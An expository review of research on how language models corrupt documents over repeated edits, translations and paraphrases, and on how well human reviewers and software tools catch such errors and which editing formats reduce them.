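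The most thorough test of whether errors build up over repeated edits seems to be DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research benchmark. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) use it to test 19 models on long chains of edits in 52 fields, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. The benchmark has 310 "work environments", about six per field. Each has a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks do not need.

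### Doing an edit and undoing it

Scoring an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoid writing one for each of the benchmark's more than 2,000 editing tasks by using *round trips*. The model carries out an edit and then an instruction that reverses it, so a perfect model would end up with the original document.

One environment contains the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A round trip with its ledger works like this:

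1. The model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and merges them into a single ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

The next round trip starts from the merged ledger, including any errors it now contains. This round trip might convert the amounts to euros and back, or rewrite the ledger for a different accounting program and then restore the old format. Each chain has ten round trips, or 20 interactions with the model. Most environments have fewer than ten tasks, so some tasks come up twice.

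The comparison at the end of a round trip does not catch every error. A payment that the model put in the wrong file may do no harm, because merging the files puts it back, but a payment that the model left out of every file is lost.

Under this method, a model that ignored both instructions and returned the document unchanged would get a perfect score. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 steps. It judged that the tested model had attempted all or part of the task in 94% of them. In about one step in six, the tested model did only part of the task. A half-finished edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

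### What the score measures

Each field has its own scoring program, which breaks a document into parts and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips count for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while changing it to 0.2 kg makes no difference.

General-purpose measures were poor substitutes for the specialised ones. When the two documents were of similar length, GPT-5.4's scores explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores. Automatic judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because the documents still looked much like the originals.

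The best-known result is that leading models "corrupt an average of 25% of document content". This means that they lost an average of 25 points on this scale, not that a quarter of the words were wrong. A recipe returned without its tips would lose 20 points, even if the tips were only two lines long.

### Scores after ten round trips

The table shows the average scores of seven of the 19 models. The last column gives the score each would have had after 20 interactions if every round trip had removed the same share of the remaining score as the first did.

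| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | under 1 |

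The 19 models lost about 50 points on average. Scoring well early did not guarantee scoring well later. For example, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip but were about 16 points apart after ten.

Python code was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions, and 17 of the 19 models met that standard for Python. In every other field, fewer than half of the models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. One likely reason is that software can check whether a program works, which lets developers train models on code automatically, while there is no such simple check for tasks like reorganising a set of accounts.

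In single round trips, GPT-5.2's score also varied with the kind of document, averaging 97 for scientific and engineering files and 90 for everyday documents. The model did somewhat worse on natural prose and slightly better on repetitive documents. That advantage is surprising because repetition made copying harder in Wen and colleagues' tests. Perhaps records that repeat the same field names are easier to tell apart than long stretches of nearly identical numbers.

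### Does the damage compound?

Errors do accumulate, but more slowly than a simple calculation suggests. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% in the first round trip. At that rate, the share of the score left after *n* round trips would be

0.943ⁿ,

which is about 56% after ten. In fact, 71.5% was left. GPT-5.4's losses shrank from 5.7% of what remained in the first round trip to less than 1% in the tenth. The model can't have improved with practice, because every session started afresh.

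Part of the explanation is that tasks repeat. In a separate experiment, Laban and colleagues had models do and undo the same edit ten times. GPT-5.4 finished with a score of 87, compared with 67 when it rotated through all the tasks for the same documents. The other three models tested also scored 18 to 23 points higher when repeating one task. New kinds of edit seem to introduce new kinds of error, while repeating an edit seems mostly to preserve what survived it the first time. The main scores would probably have been lower if every document had had ten different tasks.

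Documents also differ in how easily they are damaged. Suppose half lose 11.4% of what remains in every round trip and the other half lose nothing. The average loss in the first round trip is 5.7%, the same as GPT-5.4's. But after ten, the average score is about 65, rather than the 56 it would be if every document lost 5.7% each time, because the vulnerable half has less and less left to lose. The average decline can therefore slow even if some documents deteriorate at a steady rate.

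The losses continued past 20 interactions. In a longer run, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100, even though the model was only repeating tasks it had already done.

### A few bad edits do most of the damage

Most of the damage to documents comes from large, sudden drops, although the averages make it look gradual. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. Such failures caused at least 80% of the total loss for every model.

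By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had included a critical failure. These failures lowered the average score across all runs by 26 points, so the affected runs must have lost about 48 points each. Smaller errors lowered scores by only about six points per run. Few documents therefore scored near the average of 71.5. Many were nearly intact, and others had lost around half their score.

Better models differ from weaker ones mainly in that they fail badly less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in 38% of its runs and GPT-4o in 96%. GPT-4o lost only about four points per run to smaller errors, less than GPT-5.4 did, but after its critical failures its documents had few points left to lose.

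The failures were also concentrated in particular runs. GPT-5.4 failed critically in 13.9% of first round trips. If the risk had been the same for every document and every round trip, 78% of runs would have had at least one critical failure by the end, but only 55% did. Some documents and tasks must be much riskier than others. GPT-5.2 tended to do slightly worse on edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging files or sorting entries into classes, than on local changes.

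### Missing content and wrong content

Weaker models mostly delete content, while stronger ones mostly corrupt it, leaving it present but incorrect. Laban and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by counting the parts of each document before and after a round trip. If a ledger with 100 payments came back with 95 and a score of 80, they would attribute five of the 20 lost points to deletion and the other 15 to corruption.

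They could do this in 38 of the 52 fields. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The count can miss deletions, for example when a model drops one payment and invents another. In a second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, with deletion making up 43% of GPT-4o's failures and 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

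Recent models do much less damage overall, but the errors that remain can be harder to notice, because a ledger with a few altered amounts looks more trustworthy than one with half its entries missing.

### Longer documents, extra files and tools

Laban and colleagues varied the conditions for several OpenAI models. The table shows what happened to GPT-5.4.

| Conditions | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
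|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without the unneeded files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |

The unneeded files for the Hack Club ledger include the organisation's list of accounts and its rules on expenses, and real folders often contain similar files. Removing such files made little difference at first but added six points by the end.

To test the effect of length, Laban and colleagues cut five long documents down to several sizes. After ten round trips (20 interactions), GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on the 1,000-token versions and 59.9 on the 10,000-token ones. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. They describe this as snowballing, but the loss was only about five times as large after ten times as many round trips, so it accumulated without speeding up. With just five documents at each size, the results are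 noisy. For example, after one round trip, the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 1,000-token ones.

All four models tested did worse with tools than without, by an average of about six points after 20 interactions. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 lost the least, about three points each. This is surprising because a model that can change one line of a file and leave the rest alone should avoid most copying errors.

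The models mostly did not use the tools to make targeted edits. They could read, write and delete files and run Python code, but had no dedicated tool for replacing a single passage. GPT-4.1 usually wrote out whole files and made only 10% of its edits purely by running code, compared with 45% for GPT-5.4. Laban and colleagues had also left out tasks that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because they wanted edits that require reading the text. The experiment therefore shows that a basic set of tools is not enough to make a model edit in a targeted way, but it doesn't show that targeted editing fails.

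### How far the results apply

After the paper attracted discussion, the researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work done with little human checking between steps. Strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, but less than 1% on average in Python. The researchers add that their tool set-up was simplified, and that commercial systems can limit the damage with verification and specialised tools. This point is sound, though Microsoft has an interest in making it because it sells such systems.

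Work on slides gives this some support. *EditPPT* (2026) presents a system that identifies which objects on a slide need to change, then restricts the model to a fixed set of editing operations and checks the result. The checks helped the system recover from damaging edits. Using an open model with 27 billion parameters, the system completed tasks almost as well as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of system on DELEGATE-52, so how much of the loss it would prevent is unknown.

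The tasks also have to be reversible, which rules out much of what people ask for, such as a friendlier tone or a shorter version. Half of the interactions are therefore instructions to undo something, which few users would give. A round-trip score can't show whether the errors came from the edit or its reversal. If both did equal damage in GPT-5.4's first round trip, each caused a loss of about 3%.

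These edits are far more demanding than correcting commas, for which even 3% would be a very poor result. They restructure entire files, and the original has to be recoverable afterwards. Someone who asks for 20 light corrections to a letter should expect much less damage than the table shows. However, many real documents are longer than 5,000 tokens and real instructions are often vague, and Laban and colleagues expect both to increase the damage.

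The scores are also going out of date. Laban and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 that were released 16 months apart. After 20 interactions, the older model scored 14.7 and the newer one 71.5. There seem to be no published results for models released since GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. These newer models may well do better, but Laban and colleagues' results suggest that any gain would come mainly from severe failures becoming less frequent. Users would then go longer without trouble, but might also get out of the habit of checking for errors.

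### Many edits in one request

A single request can also contain many edits. *NetlistBench* (2026) tested this with text files that describe electronic circuits. Each instruction contained 3 to 15 edits that depended on one another, and the model had to get all of them right.

With three edits, a Claude model succeeded 80% of the time and GPT-4.1 71%. If each edit had the same independent chance of success, the rate for 15 edits would be the rate for three edits raised to the fifth power:

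| Model | 3 edits (%) | 15 edits, predicted (%) | 15 edits, actual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80 | 33 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71 | 18 | 34 |

Errors compounding from one edit to the next explain most of Claude's decline. GPT-4.1 did better than predicted, perhaps because some circuits were easier than others. Both results show that a success rate of about 93% per edit can leave a user with a wrong file most of the time after repeated edits.

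*WordEval* (2026) found a similar weakness in eight systems that edit Microsoft Word documents. Many struggled with single operations, and even the strongest scored lower when several edits had to work together in the same document. The test documents were artificial, so the scores don't indicate how often the systems make errors in ordinary Word files.

### Translating back and forth

The meaning of ordinary prose can change a lot when a weak model translates it repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) translated short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B translated a news item into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, the car was only damaged. After ten, a bus was fined $50,000 because a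 large rock had come off it. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion.

Each version is fluent, and most of the changes from one version to the next look like small slips. Together they turned a lorry driver who was fined into a car that was compensated, which no translator would do in a single step.

The results depended strongly on the choice of language. Mohamed and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check what share of the statements in each version the original supported. For news articles, this share fell four to five times as fast with Thai as with French, both for Llama and for a similar-sized model from Mistral. German and Dutch were close to French, while Chinese and Vietnamese were between French and Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less text in the languages where the share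 fell faster.

Longer chains did worse. When two models took turns and each round passed through both French and Thai, the original supported about 6% of the statements after ten rounds, or about 5% with Chinese and German added. Both chains were at 4% by the hundredth round, so nearly all the damage happened in the first ten. But adding a second model can help. With Thai alone, mixing Llama and Mistral gave better results than using Mistral on its own, because Llama was the better translator.

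These models have seven to nine billion parameters and are now old. Leading models translate far better, as the WMT results show, and would presumably drift much more slowly between English and French. The test is more useful for showing what makes drift faster or slower.

### Why some chains settle down

In the same experiments, temperature made a large difference. With the temperature close to zero, Llama's translations to and from French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed about the same. At a temperature of 1, they kept losing accuracy. A stricter prompt, which told the model to preserve the meaning entirely, also slowed the decline.

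*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) explains why a low temperature can halt the drift. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, so it should rewrite the same sentence the same way every time. Once a chain of rewrites returns to an earlier sentence, it must repeat everything that followed. In one example, Qwen2.5 7B alternated indefinitely between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

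At higher temperatures, chains of repeated edits can keep producing new sentences for hundreds of rounds. GPT-4o mini rephrased single sentences 500 times in a row at a temperature of 0.7 and produced, on average, between 104 and 163 different versions of each, depending on the kind of text. In the last 50 rounds, about two-thirds or more of the chains were still producing sentences that had not appeared before.

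Geng and colleagues counted different wordings, which doesn't measure how many errors build up. A chain can produce 100 harmless paraphrases or settle permanently on a wrong sentence.

### How "may" becomes "is"

Rewriting can change how certain a statement sounds, which is easy to overlook because the facts stay the same. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of drift in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. For example, a radiology report gave lung disease as one possible reason for an unusual space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated that the disease was the reason.

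They had five models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports five times in a row and compared each version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences more certain in the first rewrite and 40% by the fifth. If each rewrite had made a fifth of the remaining sentences more certain, the figure would have reached 67%, so this error also builds up more slowly than simple compounding would produce. Few sentences became less certain, except with Llama 3.3 70B, and that share hardly grew over the five rounds.

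By contrast, the certainty of sentences about scientific findings shifted mostly in the first rewrite. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many words such as "may" and "suggests", so later rewrites had more of them to remove, but Belem and colleagues do not claim that this explains the difference.

GPT-5.4 mini judged which version sounded more certain. Its judgements were closer to the average human opinion than a typical individual's were, but people often disagreed about certainty, so the rates are rough. The trend across rounds is more reliable because the same judge scored every round. A much larger model, Claude Opus 4.7, had the same problem, making 17% of the radiology sentences more certain in a single paraphrase.

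Belem and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero increased the changes in certainty for every model, mostly by making claims stronger. This does not contradict the translation results, because their study measured the effect after one rewrite, and Mohamed and colleagues found some loss at the start even in chains that later settled. If the most likely wording is also the more confident one, a model that always chooses it will make the same mistake every time. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero made summaries of research much less likely to overgeneralise, so the effect may depend on the task.

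More detailed instructions helped somewhat. When Belem and colleagues simply asked models to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its level of certainty in 51% of cases. When told to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the models still changed it in 40% of cases, but now weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them.

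## Are these errors easier to catch, and what reduces them?

A reader who has the source text can in principle check every statement in the output against it. But errors can be hard to notice, because most statements are right and the wrong ones read just as well. An error may be as small as a "may" changed to an "is". How much the source helps therefore depends on how many errors people find with it and how long they need.

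### How many errors people find

In *GenAudit*, Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) had four people check summaries of BBC news stories for factual errors, with the original story alongside and three minutes for each summary. The researchers had used GPT-3.5 to add errors to the summaries so that there would be enough to count. The checkers found 62% of the erroneous words. Most readers would probably find fewer, because the checkers were the best of 23 candidates and had no other task.

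People did much worse with medical records. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, showed 20 people doctors' notes next to GPT-4's summaries and asked questions about them. Some summaries contained hallucinations that GPT-4 had produced without prompting, and to answer correctly, participants had to notice that the summary and the note disagreed. They answered 12.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 75% when the summary had no errors. The questions were meant to be tricky, so the 12.5% figure doesn't show how often people catch ordinary errors. But participants had the correct information on the screen and took almost three minutes per question.

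Experts can check thoroughly, but doing so is slow. The same researchers had doctors check summaries of about 150 words against notes of about 300 words, check the links between the two, and suggest corrections. This typically took 10 to 25 minutes per summary, long enough for many doctors to write 150 words themselves.

Doctors also miss errors when checking is only part of the job. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Three-quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

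Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that a reviewer can see a false statement in the text but has to recognise when something is missing.

For translations, there is better evidence on how to help reviewers than on how many errors they miss. In *QE4PE* (2025), 42 professionals corrected machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch, some with likely errors highlighted. Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing* reports that they corrected 16% to 20% more critical errors with highlights but worked no faster. Highlights based on human corrections were only modestly better than automatic ones.

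Two careful people may disagree about where the errors are. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), one person marked 176 errors in a set of summaries and another marked 154. On a scale where 1 means identical markings, their agreement was 0.20, or 0.34 under more lenient matching. The measured share of natural errors that are caught therefore depends on whose list the researchers use, which is one reason they often insert errors themselves.

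### Is free writing harder to check?

*Beyond the Chat* (2023) provides a rough comparison. In one experiment, 35 people customised emails for a fictional travel agency with help from GPT-4, which had instructions to insert some false details about destinations such as Madagascar. The email template said nothing about Madagascar's attractions, so participants had to know the answer or look it up to check a suggestion. They rejected 23% of the false suggestions.

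That is far below the 62% for the news summaries, but the people writing emails had five minutes to produce a good one, while the news checkers were only looking for errors. Biro's doctors, who were also busy with something else, dealt adequately with 25% to 35% of the errors. Whether people are looking for errors may matter more than whether they have a source.

Having the source text may not make each check much faster, either. When participants in the email experiment chose to verify a suggestion, they took 44 seconds on average, using web searches that the software had prepared. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that people needed 46 seconds to check an AI-generated answer against the article it came from. However, facts about tourist attractions are easy to look up, and an obscure claim could take much longer to verify or be impossible to verify.

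### Help that makes checking worse

Irons and colleagues had 162 people judge answers that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had another model's explanation of the answer.

The published averages give each group's accuracy and the share of answers it accepted. If *a* is the share of wrong answers that a group accepted, then

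acceptance − accuracy = 0.3 × (2*a* − 1),

because accepting a right answer raises both figures equally. Solving for *a* gives the approximate rates in the last two columns.

| Help with checking | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74 | 9 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 81 | 16 |
| Model's explanation | 25 | 40 | 2 |

People who read the explanation missed more than half of the errors but were as confident in their judgements as the others. Their overall accuracy was only about five points lower than with the full article, because they rarely rejected a correct answer.

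The explanations were one-sided because the model was prompted to justify each answer, although participants had read that a different AI would check it. A model instructed to look for faults might have helped more. Still, a user who asks a chatbot why its summary is right may get a similarly one-sided explanation.

Showing people where to look in the source is safer than telling them what to conclude. Kambhamettu and colleagues tested summaries in which pointing at a phrase highlights the matching passage in the source. With these links, participants answered 70% of the questions about faulty summaries correctly, compared with 12.5% without them, and took 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. A model made the links, and doctors who reviewed 159 of them found 129 completely correct.

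### Can software find the errors?

The detectors that score summaries miss many errors, and so does GenAudit, a tool by Krishna and colleagues that marks the exact words that are wrong. It compares each sentence of a summary with the source, highlights the supporting passages and suggests corrections. On summaries by eight models, it flagged about 40% of the erroneous words, and 95% of the words it flagged were wrong. The researchers could make it flag more words, but this produced many false alarms.

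The table converts their rates into counts for 1,000 words of summary, of which about 40 are erroneous.

| Checker | Erroneous words flagged | Correct words flagged | Erroneous words missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAudit | 16 | 1 | 24 |
| GenAudit, set to flag more | 24 | 36 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 41 | 24 |

The tool probably misses more errors than this, because the count includes only the missed errors that people found after reviewing its suggestions. It is more useful as an aid to human checkers. The four people who checked news summaries found 79% of the erroneous words with its help and 62% without it.

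*Halluverse-M3* tests whether models are better at recognising errors in answers to questions or in summaries of dialogues. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, took correct answers and summaries and had a model insert one error into each. The error was a wrong name, a wrong relationship (such as cause or order) or a wholly invented statement. Fourteen models then saw the original and altered versions and had to say which kind of error it was. All 14 did better on answers than on summaries in all four languages. GPT-4o had the highest scores:

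| Language | Answers to questions (%) | Dialogue summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6 | 80.2 |
| Arabic | 85.1 | 76.0 |
| Turkish | 84.6 | 75.1 |
| Hindi | 81.2 | 71.6 |

These scores measure how well models detect errors, not how often they make them when they answer or summarise. The test was also easier than checking a new summary, because the models knew that there was an error and had a correct version to compare with the faulty text. GPT-4o had also inserted the errors, which may have helped it to recognise them. Invented statements were the hardest kind to detect, and GPT-4o identified 74% of those in English answers and 68% of those in English summaries.

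A model can also fail badly when asked to check someone else's work against the sources. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in a table of information from ten documents. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column. Its output described the misplaced entries as correct and gave page numbers for them.

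### Returning only the changes

If errors are hard to find afterwards, it makes sense to give the model fewer chances to make them. Suppose that the library's closing date should be 10 March, not 3 March. A model that rewrites the whole notice might return:

> The town library will close on 10 March for repairs to its roof. The council expects the work to take six weeks. Until the library reopens, members can return books to the museum.

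The date is right, but the museum is no longer "next door". A model that returns a search-and-replace instruction would write only this:

> Find: will close on 3 March
> Replace with: will close on 10 March

Ordinary software then makes the change and leaves every other character alone. Each method can go wrong in its own way:

| Problem | Full rewriting | Search and replace |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested changes | Anywhere in the text | Only where the search text matches |
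| The correction is not made | The model copies the old date | The search text differs slightly from the original, so nothing matches |
| Another mention of the date stays wrong | The model overlooks it | The model writes no instruction for it |
| What the user has to check | The whole text | The instruction, and that it worked |

The search text also has to be specific. If the model had chosen "3 March" and the notice also mentioned a meeting on 13 March, software that replaced every match would change the meeting's date to "110 March". A good tool rejects the edit unless it finds exactly one match.

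Writing a short edit instruction instead of rewriting the whole document reduces the risk of a slip more when the document is longer. At an illustrative risk of 0.01% per token, rewriting a 3,000-token report has a 26% chance of a slip, while writing a 20-token instruction has a 0.2% chance.

The measured benefits are less impressive, mainly because the available experiment did not count unrequested changes, which are the errors this format should prevent. That experiment, *Beyond the Chat*, compared an ordinary chatbot with one whose suggestions users could accept directly into their emails. People edited faster with the second, but the emails were not significantly better. DELEGATE-52 doesn't show whether the format prevents these errors either, because its tools did not include one for replacing a single passage.

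This format suits corrections and small updates. It helps little with a translation, where every sentence changes, or a summary, which is a new text.

### Comparing the versions

After a model rewrites a text, software can compare the two versions and mark every difference, as word processors do. This would reveal the missing "next door". The comparison takes little computation, but someone has to read it. After a heavy polish, the software may mark nearly every sentence, and it can't distinguish a harmless synonym from a change of meaning.

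Asking the model what it changed is a poor substitute for comparing the texts. In *Re3* (2024), GPT-4 described the differences between versions of 42 documents. It left out 21% of the edits, and 4% of the sentences in its descriptions had factual problems.

A model can be more useful for sorting the changes. The software in *Beyond the Chat* used GPT-4 to label whether each suggested edit added new information. In a sample of 200 edits, the labels agreed with a person's judgement 97.5% of the time. Having a source text helps here because a model can recognise that a claim is new without knowing whether it is true.

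When the software warned people about new information and offered web searches to check it, they rejected 44% of the false suggestions, up from 23%. They accepted the rest partly because they checked only about two of the six suggestions in a typical session. Adding a separate audit, in which a participant reviewed the finished email with the model's additions highlighted, raised the total caught to 73% but required a second round of work.

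### Letting code do the mechanical work

When a change follows a fixed rule, such as converting every price from dollars to euros, the model can write a short program to make it instead of rewriting the whole document. The program copies the rest of the text exactly and applies the same exchange rate each time. Its mistakes also tend to be regular, so a user who spots one can search for the others. For example, a program that searches only for dollar signs will miss every price written in words, such as "twenty dollars".

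An error in the program can also do more damage than a single editing slip, because one wrong rule affects every matching line. Being able to run code is not enough, since models in DELEGATE-52 did worse with tools than without them. But that test left out purely mechanical changes, so it doesn't show how much code helps with them.

### Quotations that software can match

A model that summarises a contract can support each statement with a word-for-word quotation, and software can then search the contract for it. If the quotation isn't there, the model has altered or invented it. The search takes a fraction of a second and, unlike a check by another model, doesn't depend on judgement.

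A page citation does not protect against these errors. In the data extraction test, the researchers also put random text into four entries. The model marked three of them as correct and cited supposed source pages for two of those. An exact search for the text would have exposed them. It would also catch the altered phrases that small models sometimes return when copying from a sentence.

However, a statement can be wrong even when its quotation is genuine. A summary could state that the library "will reopen after six weeks" and quote "The council expects the work to take six weeks". The software would find the quotation, but only a reader would notice that the summary presents an expectation as a certainty. Matching also cannot reveal omissions, because an omitted point has no quotation to check. Strict matching raises false alarms over trivial differences, such as curly quotation marks,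 unless the software ignores them.

I don't know of any good measurement of how many errors quotation matching prevents in ordinary summaries. The method should work best against invented content and altered figures, and do little to prevent overstatement.

### Working in short passages

Dividing a document into short passages gives the model less to confuse at one time and gives the reader a manageable amount to check. It reduces errors that become more likely per token as a text gets longer. If every token carries the same small risk, dividing the text doesn't reduce the number of errors to expect, because ten passages of 300 tokens have the same total risk as one of 3,000.

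These errors seem to be common. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 scored much lower on long documents than on short ones, so splitting a long document into ten passages and working on each separately might preserve far more of it. But many of the test's tasks, such as merging files, can't be done one passage at a time.

A model given only a short passage loses context. If it sees only one clause of a contract, it may not know that "the Premises" has a special meaning, and may translate it differently each time. The title of Karpo and Chernodub's study of grammar correction, *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, points to the same problem. A reasonable compromise is to show the model the surrounding text but ask it to change only the passage at hand.

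### A second pass to repair errors

A model can also check a finished summary against its source and rewrite whatever is unfaithful. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) had a model score summaries from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. If a summary scored below 5, the model identified the faulty words, sometimes with the type of error, then edited the summary and scored it again, for up to five rounds of editing. Most summaries passed within four rounds, but the worst cases needed about ten calls to the model to correct a summary of a few sentences.

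The table shows the results for one set of news summaries with Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest of the four models in the main tests. The first two rows are automatic measures of faithfulness, where higher is better. The last row is word overlap with a human-corrected version.

| Measure | Before editing | Edited by the model | Corrected by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 1.92 | 2.67 | 2.55 |
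| DAE | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Overlap with the human correction | 0.76 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Editing made the summaries more faithful by both measures, but it also moved them further from the human corrections. The model seems to have rewritten more than it needed to, as models also do when they correct grammar.

The gains also depend on the measure. On a second set of summaries, the same model raised the QAFactEval score from 2.43 to 3.64, but the DAE score stayed at 0.80 to two decimal places. Lee and colleagues report an "editing success rate" of almost 99% for this model on both sets, but this is the share of faulty summaries that the model changed, whether or not the change was right. The summaries also came from older systems that made many obvious errors, so there was more to repair than in a current model's work.

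Using a model to correct a summary can introduce new problems. When Krishna and colleagues used GPT-4 to correct summaries, it removed 57 of every 1,000 words, about 41 of them correct, and added 88. The added words also need checking against the source.
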